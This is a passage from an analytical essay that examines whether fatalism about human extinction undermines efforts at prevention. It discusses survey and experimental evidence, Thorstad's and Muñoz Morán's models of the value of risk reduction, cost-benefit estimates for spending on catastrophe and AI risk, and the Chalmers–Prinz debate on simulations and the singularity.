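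Dupuy sees this difficulty and answers that people should regard the catastrophe as fated except for a small chance that it fails to happen, and should act in the hope of that exception. But if the exception is a real possibility, and effort makes it more likely, then the catastrophe is only very probable. This is ordinary pessimism, which the difference-making test already allows for. A conditional warning, such as "this will happen unless we change course", could also do what Dupuy wants. Such a warning is consistent, and most people would take Anders's Noah to be giving one.

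Dupuy would probably say that conditional warnings and probabilities don't move people to act, and that only a future they see as fixed does. He may be right about some audiences. But false certainty may lead people to stop listening once a deadline passes, as Snow's ten-year deadline did, or to believe the prophecy and give up.

### What belief in doom does to people

Pinker thinks people are more likely to give up. In *Enlightenment Now* (2018), he argues that constant doomsday predictions make people resigned, because those who believe humanity is finished have no reason to forgo the convenience of fossil fuels or press their governments to rethink nuclear weapons. He cites a survey in which most of those who thought our way of life would probably end within a century agreed that the outlook is so grim that people should focus on looking after themselves and their loved ones.

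In *Public perceptions of future threats to humanity and different societal responses*, Randle and Eckersley (2015) surveyed more than 2,000 people in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. Of these, 54 per cent put the risk of our way of life ending within 100 years at 50 per cent or more, and 24 per cent (30 per cent in the American sample) put the risk of humans being wiped out that high. Eckersley (2015) reports that 47 per cent of Americans agreed that humanity faces a final conflict between good and evil, compared with just over a third of the whole sample. He connects this with the strength of Christian fundamentalism in the United States.

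About half of all respondents agreed with the statement Pinker quotes, which Randle and Eckersley label nihilism. But almost 80 per cent agreed that a better future depends on people changing how they live and see the world, which they label activism. Since the two figures total about 130 per cent, at least roughly three in ten respondents must have agreed with both. For these people, looking after their families was evidently compatible with wanting to change the world. Someone might also agree with the statement about a grim future simply because the future does look grim, so it is a poor measure of resignation.

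Pinker's figure covers only the pessimists, and it means little without the figure for everyone else. If a majority of pessimists agreed with the statement and so did about half of the whole sample, pessimism may not have made much difference. The survey also measured opinions rather than behavior. It cannot establish whether pessimism causes withdrawal or withdrawn people are more inclined to pessimism.

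The philosopher Émile Torres, who studies existential risk, criticises Pinker's argument on similar grounds. Torres finds no data behind the related claim that "collapse anxiety" explains why Americans aren't happier, and suggests that worry about the end of the world may equally well lead people to vote, donate or study the problem. It led Torres to study the problem, though one person's career is weak evidence about other people. Torres also notes that Pinker overlooks how often writers on existential risk emphasise hope. But Torres accepts that pessimism can sometimes make things worse by leading people to regard destruction as inevitable. The two therefore disagree mainly about which effect is more common.

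UBC Psychology's *Apocalyptic beliefs are no longer fringe* describes newer surveys of more than 3,400 people in the United States and Canada. Matthew Billet, who led the work, says belief in the end of the world is surprisingly common and significantly influences how people respond to global threats. His claim is broader than Pinker's, since people can respond with action as well as resignation. Surveys are also weak at separating the effect of a belief from the effects of the religion, politics and temperament that go with it.

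Experiments are better at this, although existing ones test messages rather than settled beliefs about extinction. Madalina Vlasceanu and colleagues (2024) tried 11 short interventions about climate change on more than 59,000 people in 63 countries. Frightening information most increased people's willingness to share climate messages on social media. But none of the interventions made people work harder at a tedious task that funded tree planting, and several made them work less. So a gloomy message can get people to do something easy without making them put in more effort.

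Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues (2015) combined 248 samples from studies of frightening messages, many of them about health. On average the messages changed attitudes, intentions and behaviour, and they worked better when they also told people they could do something about the danger. If the same is true of extinction, a warning will probably do more good when it comes with a policy people can support, which a fatalist cannot offer.

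## What prevention is worth when other dangers remain

Someone can accept that prevention works and still doubt that it achieves much. If a treaty saves humanity from a nuclear war but an engineered disease kills everyone a century later, the treaty has extended human survival by a hundred years, not the millions its supporters may have hoped for. This objection is related to step 5 but weaker.

Thorstad, who develops the idea, is not a fatalist and accepts that more prevention than the world now pays for could still be quite valuable. In *High risk, low reward* he argues only against the claim that the best ways of reducing existential risk today have astronomical value, far above that of fighting poverty or disease. Many people who make this claim also think the risk is very high. The philosopher Toby Ord, for example, puts the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six.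 Thorstad argues that a higher risk often makes prevention less valuable, though the opposite may seem natural.

### The simple model

Thorstad starts from a model that *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (Thorstad 2022) credits to Ord and Thomas Adamczewski. In the model, each century has the same value, *v*, if humanity survives to the end of it, and no value otherwise. The risk of extinction, *r*, is also the same in every century.

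Let *F* be the expected value of the future, meaning the average over everything that could happen, weighted by probability. With probability 1 − *r*, humanity survives the present century. It then gains *v* and faces a future just like the one it faced before, again worth *F*. So *F* = (1 − *r*)(*v* + *F*), which works out to

*F* = *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*.

The future is worth only four centuries like this one if the risk of extinction is 20 per cent per century, but 999 if the risk is 0.1 per cent.

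Suppose a policy cuts this century's risk by a fraction *f*, from *r* to (1 − *f*)*r*, and leaves the risk in later centuries unchanged. The chance of surviving this century rises by *fr*. Surviving it is worth *v* + *F*, which equals *v*/*r*, so the policy is worth *fr* × *v*/*r*, or *fv*, whatever *r* is. Halving the risk is worth half a century, whether it falls from 20 to 10 per cent or from 2 to 1 per cent, and even removing it entirely is worth only one century. The cut from 20 to 10 per cent is more likely to save humanity, but the future it saves is shorter on average, and the two effects cancel exactly.

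Halving a large risk may be harder than halving a small one, so it is fairer to compare cuts of the same absolute size. If a policy lowers the risk from *r* to *r* − *d*, the gain is *dv*/*r*. A cut of 0.1 percentage points is worth half a century when the risk is 0.2 per cent, but only a two-hundredth of a century when it is 20 per cent. A high risk that lasts therefore lowers the value of a reduction of a given size.

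Longer-lasting policies help less than one might expect. Removing all risk for the next *N* centuries adds only the value of *N* centuries, because the old risk returns afterwards. If the risk is 20 per cent per century, cutting it by a tenth in every future century gains five-ninths of a century, while cutting it by nine-tenths for ever gains 45 centuries.

Thorstad also considers cases where later centuries are worth more than this one, since they may contain more people with better lives. The table shows the value of cutting this century's risk by a tenth if the *N*th century is worth 1, *N*, *N*² or *N*³ times as much as this one.

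| Growth in value | Risk 20% per century | Risk 2% | Risk 0.2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1*v* | 0.1*v* | 0.1*v* |
| *N* | 0.5*v* | 5*v* | 50*v* |
| *N*² | 4.5*v* | 495*v* | 49,950*v* |
| *N*³ | 60.5*v* | 73,505*v* | about 75 million *v* |

The last row might describe people who settle space in every direction at once. Growth raises all the figures, but it also makes them more sensitive to the risk, so the figure rises least for someone who thinks the risk is 20 per cent.

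The result would change if the value of each century grew exponentially. At a risk of 20 per cent, the future has infinite value if each century is worth at least 25 per cent more than the one before. Thorstad replies that such growth cannot go on for ever. If income per person grew by 2.1 per cent a year, it would exceed 10¹⁰⁰ dollars within 110 centuries. He is surely right about income, but his argument still depends on a judgement about how good the distant future could be.

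### One danger against a lasting background

The simple model puts every danger into one number, while people usually work on one danger at a time. Suppose humanity faces a one-off risk *a* this century, perhaps from a particular weapon, along with a separate background risk *b* in this and every later century. Its chance of surviving the century is (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*). If someone removes the one-off risk, the chance becomes 1 − *b*, which is an increase of *a*(1 − *b*). Surviving is worth *v*/*b*, by the same reasoning as before. The gain is therefore

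*a*(1 − *b*)*v*/*b*.

With a one-off risk of 10 per cent, the results are as follows.

| Background risk per century | Gain from removing the one-off risk |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99.9*v* |
| 1% | 9.9*v* |
| 20% | 0.4*v* |
| 50% | 0.1*v* |
| 90% | 0.011*v* |
| 100% | 0 |

The gain shrinks by a factor of about 900 between the second row and the fifth, so Thorstad's worry is serious. But 0.011 of a century is still more than a year of life for everyone on Earth. The gain reaches zero only if other causes are certain to kill everyone before the century ends.

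To show that trying to prevent human extinction is futile, one must show that extinction is close as well as certain. Suppose humanity faces a 10 per cent risk of extinction now, then no other threat for 1,000 years, and then something unavoidable that kills everyone. Removing the present risk would still add an expected 100 years of human survival.

Counting only whole centuries also understates the benefit, because if humanity dies out sixty years into a century, the count omits those sixty years. A background risk of 90 per cent per century is about 2.3 per cent a year, which leaves humanity 43 years on average. If the one-off danger came at the beginning, removing it would add an average of 4.3 years rather than 1.1.

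The formula also implies that a high background risk is a reason to reduce that risk. If the background risk fell permanently from 20 to 1 per cent, removing the one-off risk would be worth 9.9*v* instead of 0.4*v*. People who work on different dangers therefore make one another's work more valuable, so it is a mistake for one person to give up on preventing war because of engineered diseases while another gives up on preventing those diseases because of war.

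### Will the danger pass?

According to the time of perils hypothesis, the background existential risk is high now but will fall to a very low level and stay there if humanity survives this period. The astronomer Carl Sagan imagined that many civilisations invent the means to destroy themselves, and that some set limits soon enough to survive while others perish.

Suppose the risk is *r* for *N* centuries, counting this one, and then falls for good to a lower level *q*. The safe future that follows is worth *S* = *v*(1 − *q*)/*q*. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction *f* is then worth

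*fv*[1 − (1 − *r*)ᴺ] + *fr*(1 − *r*)ᴺ⁻¹*S*.

The first part is the gain during the perilous centuries, and it is always less than *v*. The second part multiplies the increase in the chance of surviving this century by the chance of surviving the other perilous centuries and by the value of the safe future. With a perilous risk of 20 per cent and a cut of one-tenth, Thorstad gets these values:

| Risk per century afterwards | 2 perilous centuries | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
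|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6*v* | 0.9*v* | 0.4*v* | 0.1*v* | 0.1*v* |
| 0.1% | 16*v* | 8.3*v* | 2.8*v* | 0.4*v* | 0.1*v* |
| 0.01% | 160*v* | 82*v* | 26.9*v* | 3*v* | 0.1*v* |

Prevention is very valuable if the danger is brief and the safety afterwards is nearly complete. Thorstad compares a person who has a 20 per cent chance of dying on each day of a weekend with one who faces the same daily chance for a year. The first should try hard to survive the weekend. The second will almost certainly die whatever they do, and might do better to enjoy the time left.

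He doubts that humanity is in the first position. People who believe in the time of perils usually think the risk is high because new technology is so destructive. But future technology will be even more powerful, so by the same reasoning the risk should rise. They need some reason to expect that people will get much better at managing the risk.

Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will become wiser. Ord compares humanity to a young person who has yet to acquire virtues such as patience and unity. Thorstad replies that neither writer explains why this should happen soon, or how it would reduce the risk many times over. He estimates that if the large countries united, their government would have to consider at most twenty times as many people as each does now, so prevention would be at most twenty times as important to it. He also expects voters to reject a government much more patient than they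 are.

Thorstad's calculation leaves out the main advantage of unity, which is that united countries would have no reason to race one another. Such a world might be much safer even if people cared no more about future generations than they do now. But he is right to ask how countries would become united.

Another hope is that people will settle other planets, so that no single disaster can reach everyone. The astronomer Milan Ćirković has defended this idea. Thorstad accepts that settlements would protect humanity from asteroids and supervolcanoes, but Ord puts the total natural risk at only one in 10,000 per century. A few colonists on Mars would be little obstacle to a hostile superintelligence that had already taken over Earth, or to people who deliberately spread a disease. The distances between stars might give better protection, but not for many thousands of years. These objections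 seem decisive against the claim that settling space will make humanity safe soon.

Thorstad sets aside one more argument, that advanced AI could end the dangerous period by putting civilisation under a single controller able to manage every other risk. He says it raises questions too difficult to address in one paper. This is a large omission for step 7, because if a singularity that went well brought lasting safety, the dangerous period might be short, and avoiding a bad singularity would be worth far more than in the simple model. But nobody has shown that superintelligence would have this effect, and a controller that powerful could also make a terrible government permanent.

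In 2022 Thorstad called the time of perils hypothesis "probably false". Even a hypothesis that is probably false may account for most of the value of prevention. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the risk of extinction is 20 per cent a century for two centuries and then falls to 0.01 per cent, and a 90 per cent chance that it stays at 20 per cent for ever. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is then worth 0.1 × 160 + 0.9 × 0.1, or about 16 centuries. If they lower the first probability to one in a thousand, it is worth about a quarter of a century. Thorstad can fairly say that 10 per cent is too generous for a hypothesis with so little evidence, but no one knows how to choose the right probability, and the value of prevention depends almost entirely on it.

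### Does growth lead to safety?

Thorstad considers an argument from economics one of the best for the time of perils. Some economists think pollution rises while a country industrialises and falls once its people are rich enough to pay for cleaner production, a pattern they call an environmental Kuznets curve. Leopold Aschenbrenner proposed in *Existential Risk and Growth* that existential risk could follow the same path. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose by dying, so they should be willing to spend a growing share of their resources on safety.

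In Aschenbrenner's model, the hazard rate is proportional to *C*^ε × *H*^−β, where *C* is consumption, *H* is the output of safety goods, and the exponents ε and β measure how strongly each affects the risk. If both outputs double, the hazard is multiplied by 2^(ε − β), so it halves if ε = 1 and β = 2 and doubles if ε = 2 and β = 1. In the second case, the hazard falls only if the output of safety goods grows much faster than consumption. Aschenbrenner found that if growth raises the risk strongly enough and the returns to research shrink quickly, "it may be impossible to avert an eventual existential catastrophe". This is a mathematical version of steps 3 and 4, but it holds only under those conditions. Under others, the hazard falls fast enough for humanity to have a real chance of surviving for billions of years.

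A later version, *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024), argues that speeding up technology in every sector usually lowers the chance that a man-made catastrophe ever happens, even if it raises the risk per year for a while. One reason is that people spend less time at each dangerous stage. If weapons carry a 1 per cent risk of catastrophe per year, and a defence that makes them harmless is 50 years away, the world has a 61 per cent chance of avoiding catastrophe until then. If research goes twice as fast and the defence arrives after 25 years, the chance is 78 per cent. The other reason is that people sooner become rich enough to pay for safety.

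But speed can itself be dangerous. If going twice as fast also doubled the yearly risk to 2 per cent, the chance of getting through would be 60 per cent, so almost nothing would change. If it tripled the risk, the chance would be 47 per cent. Trammell and Aschenbrenner allow for this in a passage that 2PM's *On “Existential Risk and Growth”* (2026) quotes. They distinguish state risk, which comes from living with existing technology, from transition risk, which comes from experimenting with new technology. Faster growth raises total transition risk if the yearly risk rises more than in proportion to the speed. In the newest version (2025), they conclude that total risk is typically lowest at a growth rate above zero, because stopping growth would leave people living with existing dangers.

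Thorstad has several objections to the original model. In that model, consumption drives the risk, but the people he is answering worry mainly about AI and engineered diseases, which come from technology. Safety research can also create dangers. A machine that can push asteroids away from Earth could also push them towards it, and Ord thinks developing one would be a bad idea for this reason. Finally, the favourable results assume that society divides its resources in the best possible way, but real governments have an incentive to leave global safety to others, and politicians think about the next election.

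Trammell and Aschenbrenner partly answer the last objection by finding that faster growth typically raises the total risk only if policy failures are extreme enough or if speed adds to the danger directly. Whether current failures are that extreme is a matter of judgement. A commenter in *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a forum discussion of an early draft, pointed out that many of the draft's graphs cover hundreds of years, while people who worry about AI usually think in terms of 20 to 100. In *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner also warn that an AI running the economy might never take the necessary precautions if developers fixed its values before anyone realised that consumption was increasing the risk.

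These results do little to support fatalism. Wealth lowers the risk in these models because people choose to spend it on safety, so the optimistic results depend on policy as much as the pessimistic ones do.

### Shorter periods and more than one crisis

Arvo Muñoz Morán, in *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation*, extends the simple model to make it easier to apply. He measures time in years, lets the risk change over time, and lets an action's effect last for any number of years.

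In one example, the risk of extinction is about 0.22 per cent a year for a century, which adds up to a one-in-five chance, and 0.01 per cent a year after that. The world ends after 10,000 years in any case. Without any action, the future is worth about 5,117 years like the present one. Halving the risk for five years raises the chance of surviving those years by about 0.56 percentage points, so it adds about 0.56 per cent of 5,117 years, or 28.6 years, to the value of the future.

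He also considers a much smaller action, which cuts the risk by one part in 10,000 for five years. If the risk stays constant and future years are no better than present ones, this is worth about four and a half hours of life for all of humanity, or about 4 million years of life in total across 8 billion people. In his time of perils scenario, the same action is worth just over three days for all of humanity. If the value of later years also grows with the cube of time, it is worth more than 54,000 years. These values differ almost entirely because of their assumptions about the future, which nobody can check by observation.

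The time of perils may not be the last crisis. People who survive AI might one day have to escape a dying sun or deal with hostile aliens. Muñoz Morán adds a second dangerous century after 500 years of safety and finds that it lowers the value of the five-year action by only about a fifth. The result depends on his numbers, and a much deadlier second crisis would lower the value more. But it shows that prevention can be worth a great deal without permanent safety, provided that the safe periods are long.

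He doubts that many actions will keep working for more than 50 years. Governments repeal laws, technology changes, and someone else might have taken the same action a few years later anyway. The first years of an action's effect are also the most valuable, because humanity is more likely to still exist to benefit from them.

### What people alive today stand to gain

Most of the value of prevention discussed so far lies in centuries that nobody now alive will see. Someone who doesn't care about those centuries still has a reason to avoid being killed in the next few decades, and background risk weakens that reason much less.

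A person who can expect to live another 40 years without a catastrophe can expect about 38 if the background risk is 20 per cent per century, and about 26 if it is 90 per cent. In the simple model, raising the risk from 0.1 to 90 per cent makes the future of humanity about 9,000 times less valuable, but it takes away only about a third of this person's expected remaining years. Living people therefore have little reason to ignore one danger because others remain.

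In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Carl Shulman and Thornley apply the methods that American agencies use for road safety and pollution. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people, whether or not humanity goes extinct. They combine Ord's estimates for the next century (10 per cent for AI, 5 per cent for a full-scale nuclear war and 3 per cent for engineered pandemics) into a total risk of at least 17 per cent, or about 1.85 per cent per decade. That would give an American about a 1 per cent chance of dying in such a catastrophe in the next decade, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

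They propose a set of measures that includes better protective equipment, prototype vaccines, monitoring of waste water for new diseases, taking American missiles off high alert, and research on AI safety. They expect these to cost less than $400 billion over ten years and to lower the risk of a global catastrophe in that decade by at least 0.1 percentage points. The calculation then goes as follows:

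1. A global catastrophe would kill at least five-ninths of the world's population, so the measures lower each American's risk of death by about 0.055 percentage points.
2. For 330 million Americans, this saves about 181,500 lives on average.
3. At $7 million per life, the lowest figure the Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
4. Most of the benefit comes later than the cost, so Shulman and Thornley discount it by 7 per cent a year for ten years, which leaves $646 billion.

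About 80 per cent of that, or $517 billion, goes to Americans who are already alive. The measures therefore pass the test even if we ignore the benefits to future generations and foreigners.

The weakest number in the argument is the 0.1 percentage point reduction in risk. Shulman and Thornley defend it by asking readers to imagine a thousand worlds that resemble ours as far as the evidence shows, and to accept that the measures would prevent a global catastrophe in at least one of them. That is plausible, but it is a judgement rather than a measurement. If only living Americans count, the measures break even at a reduction of about 0.08 points, so this conservative version of the argument has little room for error.

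Shulman and Thornley think a reduction of 0.5 points is a better estimate. Combined with the department's main figure of $11.8 million per life and a 3 per cent discount rate, it makes the benefits more than 20 times the costs. However, 0.5 points is more than a quarter of the risk they attribute to the decade, which is a lot to expect from these measures. They also acknowledge that experts disagree about what the nuclear measures would achieve. On the other hand, their calculation omits the benefit of preventing smaller disasters, and they argue that the measures against pandemics would pay for themselves just by making another pandemic like Covid-19 less likely.

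They have a political reason for leaving out the far future. If preventing people from ever existing is an overwhelming loss, a government could justify almost any sacrifice by the living for a tiny reduction in risk, and voters would not accept that. Thorstad's argument doesn't undermine their proposal, because he says that some efforts may be cost-effective enough to be justified by their benefits to living people alone, and that his models do little to challenge these efforts.

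### How much to spend on AI risk

The economist Charles Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, asks a similar question about AI alone. He starts with a rough calculation: American officials value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth about $100,000 to each person, more than a year of American GDP per head. He also notes that the United States gave up about 4 per cent of its GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3 per cent. He admits that this does not show 4 per cent was the right amount.

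In his model, people choose how much of their income to consume and how much to spend on reducing a one-off risk from AI. The risk comes at the end of a period of about ten years and is 1 per cent if nothing is spent. He assumes that half of this risk cannot be removed, that spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the rest, and that each extra dollar achieves less than the one before. The model gives no weight to future generations.

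The best choice under these assumptions is to spend 15.8 per cent of GDP every year, which lowers the risk from 1 per cent to 0.67 per cent. Changing one assumption at a time gives different answers:

| Assumption | Best spending, share of GDP per year |
|---|---|
| Main case | 15.8% |
| Risk without spending is 0.5%, not 1% | 8.3% |
| Only 20% of the risk is removable, not 50% | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk, not 50% | 7.2% |
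| The risk arrives after 20 years, not 10 | 10.2% |
| Future people count as much as one extra generation | 29.5% |

Since nobody knows the right assumptions, Jones also ran 10 million simulations with values drawn at random. The initial risk ranged from 0 to 2 per cent, and the share of it that could be removed ranged from none to all. Spending a year's GDP would eliminate between 0 and 99 per cent of the removable risk. On average, the best amount to spend was 8.1 per cent of GDP. In 65 per cent of the simulations it was at least 1 per cent, which for the United States is more than $310 billion a year (Gilson 2026).

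In 33 per cent of the simulations, the best choice was to spend nothing. Jones shows that this happens when the product of three numbers is below 1: the fraction of removable risk that spending a year's GDP would remove, the number of years available, and what people would pay to be rid of the removable risk, measured in years of GDP. Even the first dollar then costs more than it is worth. In the main case, the product is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3. If spending were five times less effective, the product would be 0.6, and people would do better to consume everything. The same is true if the initial risk is only 0.1 per cent.

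Step 5 therefore holds in the extreme case of Jones's model. If effort achieves almost nothing, it isn't worth paying for, however terrible the danger. The disagreement with the fatalist is about step 4, and Jones does not try to settle whether AI risk can be reduced at all. His simulations assume that, on average, half of the risk can be removed, and he has no data to support this. With a lower average, more of the simulations would have ended in zero.

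Background risk plays a minor part in his results. He says that other dangers would make the model discount the future more heavily, but that small ones would change little. Only large, near-term dangers would remove the case for spending, because most of the benefit goes to people who expect to live a few more decades.

The model also leaves out cheap measures. Jones treats safety as something people buy with a share of their income, but an agreement between rivals might lower the risk at very little cost. He told Gilson that AI companies are in a prisoner's dilemma, as in the first arms-race table. More money for research would not solve that problem by itself. The model also assumes that people choose once, knowing how well spending works, while a real government could spend a little first, see what it achieves, and then decide whether to continue.

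## Would humanity destroy itself before a singularity?

Work on making superintelligence safe achieves nothing if everyone dies before superintelligence arrives. One of the two routes to step 7 depends on this. Chalmers answered two versions of the worry in 2012, when the *Journal of Consciousness Studies* devoted two special issues to his paper on the singularity. The issues contained more than 20 commentaries, according to Awret's (2012) introduction. By Chalmers's count, about four contributors thought a singularity likely, about eleven leaned that way, three (including Prinz) were mildly sceptical, and about seven (including McDermott) rejected the idea outright.

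### Prinz's argument from simulation

In *Singularity and Inevitable Doom*, Prinz claims that Chalmers's argument proves both too much and too little. He says that if the reasoning is right, a singularity has already happened and we are therefore doomed. But he finds the reasoning problematic, and someone who doubts Chalmers's premises, as he does, need not expect doom.

As Chalmers reconstructs it, the argument runs like this:

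1. If singularities are likely, there has probably been one already.
2. Superintelligent beings would create many simulated worlds, so simulated people outnumber unsimulated ones.
3. We are therefore probably simulated ourselves.
4. Our creators would destroy us before we built a superintelligence that could threaten them.
5. So a catastrophe will probably prevent a singularity in our world.

The middle step of the argument comes from *Are you living in a computer simulation?* (Bostrom, 2003). Bostrom argues that at least one of three things is true: humanity will very probably go extinct before it reaches a "posthuman" stage, with technology far beyond ours; posthuman civilisations hardly ever simulate their own history; or we almost certainly live in a simulation. The third option is based on counting people. If one civilisation simulated its whole history 1,000 times, 1,000 out of every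 1,001 people with lives like ours would be in the simulations.

Chalmers partly sympathizes with Bostrom's argument, but he attacks the claim that our creators would destroy us. He thinks most simulations probably run unobserved, because superintelligent scientists could leave millions running at once, as people now leave programs running overnight, and collect statistics at the end. The main danger to the scientists would be leakage, in which something in a simulation affects the world outside. Chalmers thinks this danger is greatest when somebody is watching, and that the scientists could devise safeguards for other cases. They would then have little reason to stop us, so he concludes that "our future is unthreatened".

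That is too optimistic. The makers of a simulation could stop it without watching it, by writing a program that ends any run in which the inhabitants get close to superintelligence. They might also end it once they had their statistics, or because simulating a superintelligence takes too much computing power. But Prinz's argument works only if the creators are likely to stop us, and we know nothing about their motives. Chalmers shows that this assumption lacks support, though he doesn't show that we are safe.

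The argument also requires that we live in a simulation. Harris, in *The Simulation Argument Reconsidered*, reports that Bostrom put the probability of this at about 20 per cent in 2005 and Chalmers at about 25 per cent in 2022. Even if every creator stopped its simulated people before they reached superintelligence, someone who accepted Chalmers's figure would put the chance of our being stopped this way at only about 25 per cent.

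A fatalist could instead appeal to Bostrom's first option, extinction. If the chance that we are simulated is only 20 per cent, the other two options have a combined probability of 80 per cent. But almost all of that could belong to the option that advanced civilisations hardly ever simulate their history, perhaps because they find it boring or cruel. Bostrom's argument doesn't determine how to divide the 80 per cent.

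Simulators might also respond to what we do, in which case our policies could affect whether we survive. The philosopher Preston Greene considers the possibility that they would end our universe because we built simulations of our own or ran experiments to find out whether we live in one. He argues that this risk gives us a reason to doubt that building simulations is worth it on average. If other civilisations reason the same way, few of them will build simulations, and we are less likely to be in one. Greene's argument therefore suggests a precaution and also weakens Prinz's starting point.

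Bostrom's paper "AI Creation and the Cosmic Host", as summarised on the website *The Simulation Argument*, suggests that simulators or other very powerful beings may have norms, and that we may have reason to build a superintelligence that respects them. The creators Prinz imagines would instead want us not to build superintelligence at all. Since nobody knows which kind of creator we have, if any, the safest conclusion is that such speculation gives little guidance on AI policy.

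In *Why Running Simulations May Mean the End is Near*, an essay for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, Torres describes another way simulations could lead to our extinction. If we come to run large numbers of simulations, our own simulators are probably simulated too, and so are theirs. A shutdown at any level would end every world inside it. If there were ten levels above ours, each with a 1 per cent chance of shutting down in a given century, we would have about a 10 per cent chance of disappearing in that century. Bostrom replies that every level must also supply the computing power for the levels below it, which makes a tall stack less likely. Refraining from running simulations would not protect us in this case, because our simulations would be evidence that the levels above us exist, not the cause of their existence. This is about as close as the literature on simulations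 comes to a danger that no policy can reduce, but it is far from certain and has nothing to do with war.

### Ordinary catastrophes and "absent defeaters"

According to Chalmers, Prinz suggests that disease, environmental destruction or weapons may destroy us before a singularity. Chalmers answers "Perhaps so, perhaps not", and says he is content with the limited conclusion that there will be a singularity unless defeaters prevent it.

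This protects Chalmers's argument, but it doesn't help anyone decide what to do. His conclusion would be equally true whether the chance of a defeater were 1 per cent or 99 per cent, but preparing for superintelligence would be worth much more at 1 per cent. He acknowledges in his original paper that considerations about AI cannot settle the likelihood of a nuclear war or a decision to stop.

If an earlier catastrophe is likely, it would be worth trying to prevent. Anyone who says "we'll be dead first" must therefore show both that the catastrophe will come first and that step 4 holds for it. Without step 4, Prinz's remark about ordinary catastrophes supports only a change of priorities.

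### McDermott's priorities

McDermott (2012), in *Response to The Singularity by David Chalmers*, thought environmental catastrophe followed by nuclear war was a more important subject than the singularity. Chalmers replies that both subjects can matter. He says that if there is even a 1 per cent chance of a singularity in the next century, it is clearly a good idea for at least a hundred people to be thinking hard about it now. That would still leave thousands to think about the internet, which the philosopher Daniel Dennett had called the more pressing subject, and millions to think about the environment.

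The 1 per cent is the chance that a singularity happens, so it already allows for the chance that something prevents it. Suppose a pessimist is 90 per cent sure that humanity will destroy itself this century, and thinks a singularity has one chance in ten if it doesn't. Together these give a singularity a 1 per cent chance, so even this pessimist meets Chalmers's condition.

He doesn't explain why the right number is a hundred, but a rough calculation suggests it is modest. Suppose that, if a singularity happens, the work of those hundred people would lower the risk that it kills everyone by one part in 10,000. If the chance of a singularity is 1 per cent, their work would lower the overall risk of extinction by one in a million. In a population of eight billion, that is equivalent to saving 8,000 lives on average, or 80 for each person working on it. The figure of one in 10,000 is invented,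 and a sceptic may say that the true figure is zero.

Chalmers also replies to the sceptic that thinking about the singularity may not improve the outcome, but nobody can make a reasoned judgement about that without first thinking about it a good deal. This is a sensible reply to someone who declares the problem hopeless in advance. It justifies a first look, but not unlimited further work if that look finds nothing useful. Far more than a hundred people now work on the dangers of AI, so McDermott's question has become harder to dismiss. Whether the next talented graduate should work on AI or on nuclear war depends on what one more person could achieve in each field, which Chalmers's argument doesn't address.

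Institutions can look at several dangers together. In a single report for the US Department of Homeland Security and its emergency agency, FEMA, RAND (2024) assessed the risks from AI, asteroid and comet impacts, nuclear war, rapid climate change, severe pandemics and supervolcanoes. Research on one of these doesn't have to take people away from the others, and comparing them is the only way to find out whether McDermott had the order right.

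McDermott's other objection, which does not depend on war, was that superintelligence may be impossible. If each generation of machines improves on the last by a smaller and smaller amount, he argued, intelligence will approach a limit. For example, gains of 10 points, then 5, then 2.5 and so on never add up to more than 20. Chalmers replied that his definitions require every step to exceed some fixed minimum, so his series cannot level off. This answers the mathematical point, but it also makes the premise that each generation can build the next a stronger claim, which McDermott could simply reject. If McDermott is right, people who prepare for a singularity are wasting their time even if humanity survives for a million years.

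### Which comes first depends on how long we wait

Suppose a global catastrophe has a 1 per cent chance of happening each year, and one catastrophe in twenty kills everyone. The yearly risk of extinction is then 0.05 per cent. These rates are illustrative, although 1 per cent is close to some of the estimates for nuclear war discussed earlier. The chances of a catastrophe and of extinction before a singularity are as follows.

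| Years until a singularity | A catastrophe comes first | Extinction comes first, if 1 catastrophe in 20 kills everyone | Extinction comes first, if 1 in 100 does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 95% | 14% | 3% |
| 50 | 39% | 2.5% | 0.5% |
| 10 | 10% | 0.5% | 0.1% |

The top left figure is the strongest support for the fatalist's case. If "within centuries" means 300 years, a catastrophe before superintelligence is almost certain. But only extinction guarantees that nobody will be left to build superintelligence or be harmed by it, and the chance that extinction comes first is only 14 per cent. There is therefore still an 86 per cent chance that humanity will survive long enough for preparations for superintelligence to matter, provided that people continue the work or pass it on.

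For the fatalist to be right, extinction would have to be almost certain to come before a singularity. A 99 per cent probability would require a yearly extinction risk of about 1.5 per cent if the singularity were 300 years away, 9 per cent if it were 50 years away, and 37 per cent if it were 10. At a yearly risk of 9 per cent, humanity would have an average of about eleven years left. If most catastrophes leave survivors, that risk would also mean that catastrophes were happening nearly every year, and people would have noticed them.

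One in twenty may be too high for nuclear war with today's weapons, since some people would probably survive even a nuclear winter. The researcher Jeffrey Ladish adds in *Nuclear War Is Unlikely To Cause Human Extinction* that humans tolerate large temperature changes better than most mammals, and that war planners know about nuclear winter and can consider it when choosing targets.

A commenter on the forum version, *Nuclear war is unlikely to cause human extinction*, agrees about current arsenals but warns that the next arms race could be much bigger. The United States was spending over $700 billion a year on its military, about a thirtieth of its GDP, compared with about a tenth at the height of the Cold War. The commenter puts the full cost of a nuclear-armed long-range missile at $50 million to $100 million. If the country went back to spending a tenth, the extra $1.4 trillion or so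 would pay for 14,000 to 28,000 of these missiles a year, although factories could not build them that fast at first. The possibility of such a buildup is a good reason not to treat one in twenty, or any other figure, as fixed for three centuries, though it matters much less if superintelligence is ten years away.

### When might advanced AI arrive?

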